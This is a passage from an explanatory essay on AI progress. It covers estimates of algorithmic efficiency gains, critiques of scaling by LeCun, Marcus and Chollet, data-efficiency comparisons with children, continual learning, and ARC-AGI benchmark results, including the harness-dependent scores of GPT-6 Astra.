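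The total is much less certain because the 2023 budget is at least ten thousand times larger than any run in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The main finding is more certain, since the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

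### Structure and compute depend on each other

By these estimates, an LSTM would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and a good balance of model size and text. So one structure can need over a thousand times as much compute as another to reach the same performance. The simulated fly brain with shuffled connections also suggested that structure affects what a given amount of compute can achieve.

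But the transformer's structure helped that much only for people with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. A researcher limited to small runs would have seen the transformer as a useful but unremarkable improvement. Some ideas may even look harmful in small tests but prove valuable in large ones.

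It is hard to tell how much past progress came from methods, because some old discoveries kept becoming more valuable as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes this scale dependence as moderate evidence that attempts to hold back algorithmic progress won't work unless they also limit compute.

Effective compute also depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built by the same recipe. The compute-equivalent gain of these same models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

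The main benefit of better designs may be that they make large training runs possible, rather than more efficient. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) argues that much research on models has gone into preventing large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such work can have almost no compute-equivalent gain in a small experiment, but without it a developer couldn't use a hundred thousand chips.

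### How fast are methods improving?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve: 8, 6 and 7½ months. But one is for training compute, another is for the cost of running open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Estimates of training efficiency alone differ much more.

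The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. It draws trend lines through the models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute. Patel and Han's estimates are at the low end. They retrained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Anson Ho, the first author of two of the studies in the table, gives his guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

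| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to larger budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, main method | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, two other methods | 10× and 20× |
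| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Benchmark scores, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Over three years, the lowest rate makes training 4 times as efficient and the highest 216,000 times.

Studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. The roughly tenfold compute saving from the first reasoning models works out to a factor of 3.2 a year when spread over two years, but only 1.2 over eleven. Studies that start in 2023 and include reasoning training will therefore find faster progress than those that cover the previous decade and leave it out.

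The studies also differ in what they count as progress, such as the compute saved by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps developers catch up with an existing model but doesn't let them surpass the best one.

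Better training text also contributes a lot. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from data over six years and a 3.7-fold gain from models. The two gains didn't multiply in this experiment either, since the yearly rate of 1.57 implies a joint gain of about 15-fold, not 44-fold. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, makes the same case based on the industry's shift to heavily filtered and synthetic text, though it also cites signs that real changes to algorithms have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from nearly everything.

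Finally, trend lines through a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used perhaps a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, over a year. The timing of releases also affects the other trend lines, though less obviously.

The low estimates are more reliable about cause and effect because the researchers changed one thing at a time. But they come from models far smaller than those at the frontier and leave out post-training, so they probably understate recent progress. A range like Ho's, 2 to 50, is a fair summary but too wide for effective compute to be a precise measure.

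### Old tasks for less compute, and new tasks

Even a precise estimate would combine two kinds of improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates them in a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much useful work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Writing better code with the same compute counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task. They aren't interchangeable across research as a whole. In his example, no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

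In Tadepalli's model, efficiency alone soon reaches a limit, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, then even with unlimited efficiency it can multiply research output by at most

**1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))**

Here σ describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, borrowed from a model of the whole economy, since nobody has estimated it for AI research. With half the tasks automated, the limit is about 6 times the output of the human researchers alone, and with 90 percent automated, it is about 370 times. Raising the automated share from 50 to 90 percent therefore matters far more than any further gain in efficiency at 50 percent.

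Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware or more people. New capabilities alone wouldn't be enough, because a fixed supply of compute would have to cover more tasks. Sustaining the acceleration this way would require a score above 1 for both capability and efficiency progress. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty.

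A rise in effective compute could mean that AI does the same tasks with less computation or that it has begun to do new ones. Forecasts of general intelligence are mostly about whether AI will be able to do new tasks.

### Parts that more compute might not supply

Some researchers think no amount of compute will give current designs certain abilities. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models lack an internal model of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. In a 2022 position paper he proposed a different architecture, in which one part predicts the consequences of possible actions and another uses those predictions to choose an action. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are good at cases similar to their training examples but don't reliably learn rules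 that apply to every case, such as the rules of arithmetic. He wants to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols.

If they are right, the missing part has no finite compute-equivalent gain. A scaling law fitted to existing models can't show this in advance, because loss can keep falling smoothly even if the ability never appears.

Events seemed to support the critics for a while. According to Transformer, headlines in late 2024 declared that scaling was dead, and many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5, released the following February. *Large language models are general but not that general* adds that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles with some simple websites. Researchers may have to collect or generate a lot of job-specific data to make it good at a particular job.

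LeCun also argues mathematically that long chains of reasoning should almost always fail. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 percent after 10,000.

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write out chains of that length and often get the right answer. They can correct mistakes along the way, so errors don't have to accumulate as the formula assumes. The error rate isn't fixed either. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. The evaluation group METR reports that the length of tasks leading systems complete with a 50% success rate has doubled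 about every 131 days since 2023. In Ord's model, the failure rate has therefore halved at the same pace, falling to about a fiftieth of its earlier level in two years.

Most of these systems are still transformers, which is strong evidence against the claim that the design had reached its limit by 2024. It is weaker evidence for scaling, because training compute grew slowly for part of this period and Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. Larger pre-training runs alone were not enough in 2024, but what was missing turned out to be largely a matter of training rather than a new architecture.

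Many of the best systems now run programs or use proof checkers, which manipulate symbols by exact rules, much as Marcus recommended. The largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. LeCun's objection about the physical world is harder to test with such tasks, but no robot can do a bee's daily work, which is consistent with his objection.

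## Learning efficiency

François Chollet's criticism concerns how machines acquire the abilities they already have, whereas LeCun and Marcus point to abilities that current designs may lack. If a program needs a million examples to learn what a person learns from five, Chollet considers the program far less intelligent, even though both end up with the same skill. If he is right, growing compute can raise test scores without making machines much more intelligent, since one use of compute is to train on more examples.

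### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. For a single task, his formula comes down to

**intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

The full version averages this over many tasks, weighted by how much people value each, and over the different courses that training could take.

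Skill is the average score on the test. The other three terms depend on the lengths of computer programs, as complexity does in Legg and Hutter's formula. They all refer to the shortest program that performs the task at the required level:

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's built-in knowledge supplies before training.
- Experience is the relevant information in the training data that is new to the system, divided by the program's length. If a slow learner has to meet the same fact ten times, the fact can count ten times, so experience can be greater than 1.
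- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing for somebody who has the untrained system and the simplest program that handles every training example. It is zero if the test requires nothing new.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 10 million | 200 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Skill (share of test games won) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
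| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.1 | 0.8 |

System A used 100,000 times as much compute and wins more often, but System B scores eight times as high. A had met nearly every situation before the test, so it had little left to work out. These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate the real ones exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's score. Chollet also thought researchers should compare systems at the same level of skill, which here would mean stopping A's training once it won 80 percent of its games.

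Compute doesn't appear in the formula. Chollet mentions efficient use of compute, time and energy as things that others could add.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet ties his measure to tasks that matter to people, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

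### Does it matter how a machine learned?

A program that can find tumours on scans is useful to a patient however many scans it was trained on. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, judge machines by what they can do. They start from the premise, quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that such systems already exist by reasonable standards. Slow learning is also less of a drawback for a machine than for a person, because a developer can train a model once and then run millions of copies, while every child has to start again.

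Chollet replies that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task, by building in knowledge or adding data, without making it any better at unfamiliar ones. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data it could master any video game, although it would understand nothing beyond its table. His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

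In posts quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, Chollet says the point of general intelligence is to handle situations that neither evolution nor experience has prepared one for. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to Chen and colleagues that success on benchmarks does not by itself amount to general intelligence.

Chollet's argument works well against OpenAI Five but less well against a language model that can write programs, translate poetry and explain tax law. Developers didn't train it separately for each task, and a system with enough skills may rarely encounter a task that is entirely new. Still, learning efficiency matters wherever examples are scarce, as in a new job or a new field of research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether intelligence is only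 the efficient acquisition of skills but treats this as one sign of intelligence. Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Researchers often use 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child has heard or read by about age 12. That is roughly 23,000 words a day.

At 1.4 tokens per word, the largest Llama 3 model's 15.6 trillion training tokens come to about 11 trillion words:

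**11 trillion ÷ 100 million ≈ 110,000**

The model therefore received about 110,000 times as many words as the child, who would need 1.3 million years to hear them all. Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to nearly 260,000, though the number of tokens per word varies between languages and models.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning efficiency, because the model ends up knowing far more. It can answer questions about medicine, law and organic chemistry in several languages, which no 12-year-old can do. A fair comparison would measure how much text each needs to reach the same skill. In a podcast interview, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make (Patel, 2025).

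Children also learn from their eyes, ears and bodies. Moravec's figures for the retina allow a rough estimate of how much they see. If each of an eye's million nerve fibres sends ten one-bit signals a second, and a child is awake for 12 hours a day, one eye delivers about 240 terabytes in 12 years. Llama 3's training text, at about four bytes per token, is about 62 terabytes.

Most of what children see is nearly identical to what they saw a moment earlier, so it adds little experience in Chollet's sense. Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although children that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety. Children born blind also learn to speak, so sight can't be essential for learning language efficiently.

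### What evolution supplies

Perhaps children need so little data because evolution has already trained them. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, points out in *Andrej Karpathy* (Patel, 2025) that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, which is too little time to learn how. He calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a machine the starting point that animals inherit.

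But evolution can't have passed on anything like a training set. Patel puts the human genome at three gigabytes. By Moravec's rule of one byte per synapse, the brain holds about 33,000 times as much, so the genome can't specify each connection. Chollet says evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a long time. He thinks humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and space, most of which other primates share.

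Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. He doesn't think it explains mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn these subjects easily, which suggests to him that people have a better way of learning.

That better way of learning could be a product of evolution, as Patel suggested. Chollet's measure would still credit it to the learner, because he subtracts inherited knowledge about the world but regards inherited ways of learning as part of intelligence. Evolving those ways of learning, however, may have taken an enormous amount of compute. Cotra estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which is 10¹⁷ times her figure for one human lifetime.

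### Training models on 100 million words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow 100 million and 10 million words and focus on tests of grammar. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the fourth round, which keeps both limits and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

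According to the organisers, the winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn the grammatical and language-understanding skills tested in the contest from far less than 110,000 times a child's data. But the winning models can't do most of what a large model does. Many entries in that round also tried to copy childhood by presenting easy text before difficult text, which mostly didn't help.

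*BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the idea to other languages, reports that only 39 percent of the training text in the first collections resembled what children encounter, while the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. A deeper problem, according to *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), is that with so little text, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its architecture, training procedure and starting values, and so largely on the researchers' choices. In Chollet's terms, a good BabyLM result may reflect better priors, and it doesn't necessarily show how children learn.

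After the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its average score. Entrants had a limit on text but not on compute, so they could evidently get higher scores from the same text by using more compute.

### How far compute can replace data

This matters to large developers too, because they are running short of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by 3 percent and pre-training compute grows fourfold. At those rates, text would grow by 16 percent and compute by a factor of about 1,000 over five years.

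The simplest way to use the extra compute is to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and that worthwhile gains continue until about 16 passes and end at 40. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that a model trained too many times on the same text eventually gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen, because it overfits, learning the peculiarities of its examples instead of general patterns.

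Kim and colleagues tested how far they could push this limit with better methods. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about 140 million words, and set no cap on compute. With the standard method, both more passes over the data and larger models eventually stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then made two changes. First, they used much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters toward zero and so discourages a model from memorising details. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Second, they trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions, a method called ensembling. This probably helps because each model picks up different features of the text.

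| Method | Loss | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best result | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size and number of models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The saving is how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. Among the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, one 1.4-billion-parameter model had a saving of 2.09, and five such models together had a saving of 3.75.

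On a logarithmic scale, the single model provides more than half of that 3.75-fold saving, though it has only a little over twice as many parameters as the best standard model. Most of its benefit must come from weight decay, since making the standard model that large worsened its performance. Using five models instead of one takes five times as much compute and cuts the data needed by a further factor of 1.8. So compute can replace some data, but only when the method lets the model use the extra compute.

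A developer doesn't have to keep running all the models. Kim and colleagues used eight small models to generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original text. That model kept 83 percent of the improvement. Even when only one model of the same size generated the text, the newly trained model did better than the one that generated it, as long as the mixture included the original text.

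Kim and colleagues achieved their largest data saving by giving an existing Llama model extra training in mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving, which is generous because they improved the training settings for the small dataset but kept the original settings for the large one. With the small dataset, better settings alone raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

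Other methods may save more data. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore deliberately damaged text, tolerate repeated training data better than ordinary models because the damage differs on each pass. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies part of this idea to ordinary models by randomly hiding some of the input, and also reports data savings.

A 17.5-fold saving is small beside a ratio of 110,000, but the brain may also be using more compute to learn from less data, on a much larger scale than in these experiments. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10²³ operations in 12 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word it hears. The largest Llama 3 used about 3.4 × 10¹² for each word of training text. By this rough estimate, the child learns from 110,000 times fewer words but uses about 1,100 times as much compute per word, so its total compute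 is still about 100 times lower than the model's. Carlsmith's range is wide, however, and the brain uses much of its compute for seeing and moving. Sutskever mentioned that neurons might do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

Compute and learning efficiency are therefore partly interchangeable if efficiency means using less text, but less so by Chollet's definition. When a model needs 16 passes over a text to learn what a better learner absorbs in one, each pass that still teaches it something adds to its experience. The extra passes make the model more skilful, but not necessarily more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

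### Learning after training

A model's parameters change during training and usually stay fixed after release. The model can still learn within a prompt. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model may play it well for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts without those rules. Developers can have the model save notes and read them later, though this doesn't change its parameters.

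Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the contents of its prompt to working memory. A model usually answers questions about a book better if the user includes the relevant chapter in the prompt. Patel tried to quantify the difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of parameters for each token of training data, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in a prompt, 35 million times as much. This ratio compares storage space and doesn't measure how much the model learns. One of Llama 3's tokens can be written in only 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes can't be new information about the world.

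Some experimental systems do adjust their parameters for each new problem. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with 7 million or even 76,000 parameters that do well for their size on Chollet's ARC puzzles by training on individual puzzles. This training helps with that puzzle, whereas an employee keeps building on years of experience.

In 2025 this kind of lasting improvement, called continual learning, became a central point in the debate over how close AGI was. A June essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argued that large companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get ordinary human work out of language models, not because their managers were old-fashioned. It attributed this difficulty partly to the models' inability to learn on the job. Karpathy said in October that you couldn't just tell an agent something and expect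 it to remember. He listed this among several weaknesses and thought fixing them all would take about a decade, but he described the estimate as intuition based on some 15 years in the field.

Sutskever went further in November and questioned the goal itself. AGI is usually imagined as a finished mind that can do every job, and he argued that a human isn't an AGI by that standard, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined a superintelligent system as an eager 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so he had a commercial reason to think that ideas would matter more than scale. His argument doesn't depend on that motive, but outsiders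 can't test the learning principle he had in mind because he declined to describe it.

One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the parameter changes a network makes while training on new material can destroy what it learned before. In the Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, Sutton called this "totally curable" with ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units. Published experiments mainly show that the method keeps a network able to learn new things, which is a different problem from remembering old ones. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that learning has to continue in any case, because the world is far more complex than any model of it and a fixed model will always be out of date.

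If continual learning works, slow learning may matter less for machines than for people. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn many different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. Continual learning would also make training compute harder to define, since a model's training would never be finished. Two copies could start with the same training compute and have quite different abilities a year later.

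## Measuring problem-solving directly

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, but a test can limit how much a solver gains from knowledge and practice. If every task is new and needs only what a small child knows, a high score has to come mostly from working things out. Chollet published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), alongside his definition in 2019. Tests like this try to measure problem-solving ability itself, rather than the compute used to achieve it. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs ARC-AGI, also records the cost of each attempt.

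### Puzzles, harder puzzles and games

A task in ARC-AGI-1 is a picture puzzle. The solver usually sees three to five pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 squares to a side. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape across a red line. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any square is wrong. The rules involve only objects, counting, simple geometry and goals, so knowing law or chemistry doesn't help.

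ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced in March 2025, keeps the first version's format, but its tasks combine more steps. Vahdati and colleagues, who surveyed 82 approaches to the tests, put the average at 2.7 steps, up from 1.3. This makes blind search much harder. With 100 possible operations, a program has to try 100 one-step rules but a million three-step ones.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation set a human standard by having about 500 members of the public play the games and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. A program's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that median. Since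 each action gives the player more experience of the game, this score comes closer to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency than counting right answers does, although it does not account for what the program learned before the game began.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the tasks in each version, but that doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the average person gets 76 percent on the first version and 60 percent on the second. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games of the third.

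### From 5 percent to 99.9 percent

For years, bigger language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Simple programs that tried many rules had reached up to 50 percent. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used far more compute. The table gives later results, with the cost per task where ARC Prize gives it. The December 2025 and February 2026 results come from the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, and the July results come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

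| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, less compute | 75.7%, $26 | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, more compute | 87.5%, $4,560 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5%, $11.64 | 54.2%, $15.72 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0%, $1.88 | 68.8%, $3.64 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0%, $7.17 | 84.6%, $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

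The games looked much harder at first. In May 2026 ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models often recognized an action's immediate effect but failed to infer a general rule from it, and some mistook the game for one they knew from training. By late July GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 percent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under one set of conditions and 99.9 percent under another.

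### What o3 bought with more compute

The o3 preview is a good test of inference compute because ARC Prize ran the same system at two settings. For each task, the lower setting sampled 6 attempts, using about 335,000 tokens and taking 1.3 minutes. The higher setting sampled 1,024 attempts, using 57 million tokens and taking 13.8 minutes, and required 172 times as much compute.

The extra compute cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, or about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. More inference compute therefore raises scores, but the returns diminish quickly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the same pattern across reasoning models, whose scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

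Sampling more attempts can't explain the jump from 5 percent to 75.7 percent. ARC Prize argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced o3's results, because the older models mostly retrieved memorised patterns, whereas o3 could combine what it knew into a new procedure for each task. The foundation could only speculate about how o3 did this, since OpenAI hadn't published the method. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with, so some of the jump may have come from practice.

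### Scale or efficiency?

Vahdati and colleagues accept that scores have risen but doubt that systems have become much better reasoners. They point out that the cost of a top score on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 390-fold in a year, from roughly $4,500 per task for o3 to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of the fall to sampling fewer attempts.

The o3 preview's lower setting allows a fairer comparison because it used only 6 attempts. It cost $26 per task and scored 75.7 percent. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much and scored 90.5 percent. The survey also lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 84.7 percent for $0.17 per task, about 1/150 of the price of o3's lower setting. Fewer samples can't explain a drop that large. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, so some of the saving may reflect lower profit margins or cheaper chips, but cheaper chips alone couldn't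 come close to cutting the price by a factor of 150 in a year.

The survey puts the human cost at $0.30 to $0.60 per task and says that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much. But by its own figures, Gemini 3 Flash was already cheaper than a person on ARC-AGI-1 and scored higher than the average individual.

ARC-AGI-2 provides a stronger argument. In ARC Prize's 2025 competition, entrants had a budget of about $50 for 120 tasks and no internet access, so they had to use small models. The winning entry, NVARC, scored 24 percent at $0.20 per task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think later reached 84.6 percent at $13.62. Vahdati and colleagues take the gap as a sign that much of the higher score came from spending more money. They also found that every approach did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, often by a factor of two or three, and concluded that current systems share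 a fundamental weakness in combining rules.

That weakness shrank quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro's score fell by 36 points between the two versions, Claude Opus 4.6's by 24 and Claude Opus 5's by 7. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90 percent on both versions at a negligible cost per task. High scores on these puzzles evidently no longer require heavy spending on inference.

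Scale may still have helped through training. Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.23 per task, well above NVARC's 24 percent for nearly the same price. It was probably trained with vastly more compute, which the price per task doesn't show. Developers may also have trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles. The evidence since the survey goes against its claim about inference costs, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training compute, better methods or more practice.

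### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, the software that gives a model the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it grows too long.

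OpenAI had complained about the first arrangement in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh after each action because the harness threw away its reasoning. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the tokens it produced to a sixth. OpenAI wanted its model to look better, of course, but ARC Prize then tested the same idea itself on Astra. These are its results at four of the six levels of reasoning effort, with the total cost of each run:

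| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at the high setting, the gap is larger, at 45 points. Every run used the same model, so training compute can't explain the differences. Inference spending can't explain them either, because the better harness cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens.

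Astra's costs in the table also follow the opposite pattern from o3's. Within each harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost the most, and the run with the most reasoning effort cost the least. This is probably because reasoning before acting lets the model finish in fewer turns, and every turn costs money. Ranking these twelve runs by cost would often place a worse run above a better one.

The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the test, but rules out harnesses built to solve it. He grants that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". An employer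 who wants to use Astra would care more about the higher score, since the product includes the memory features.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. That is still a very large improvement, and the harness doesn't explain it. More training compute might, but OpenAI hasn't published how much it used for Astra.

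With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Astra tracked each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In Chollet's terms, it needed less experience of the game than people did, though it had far more experience outside the game.

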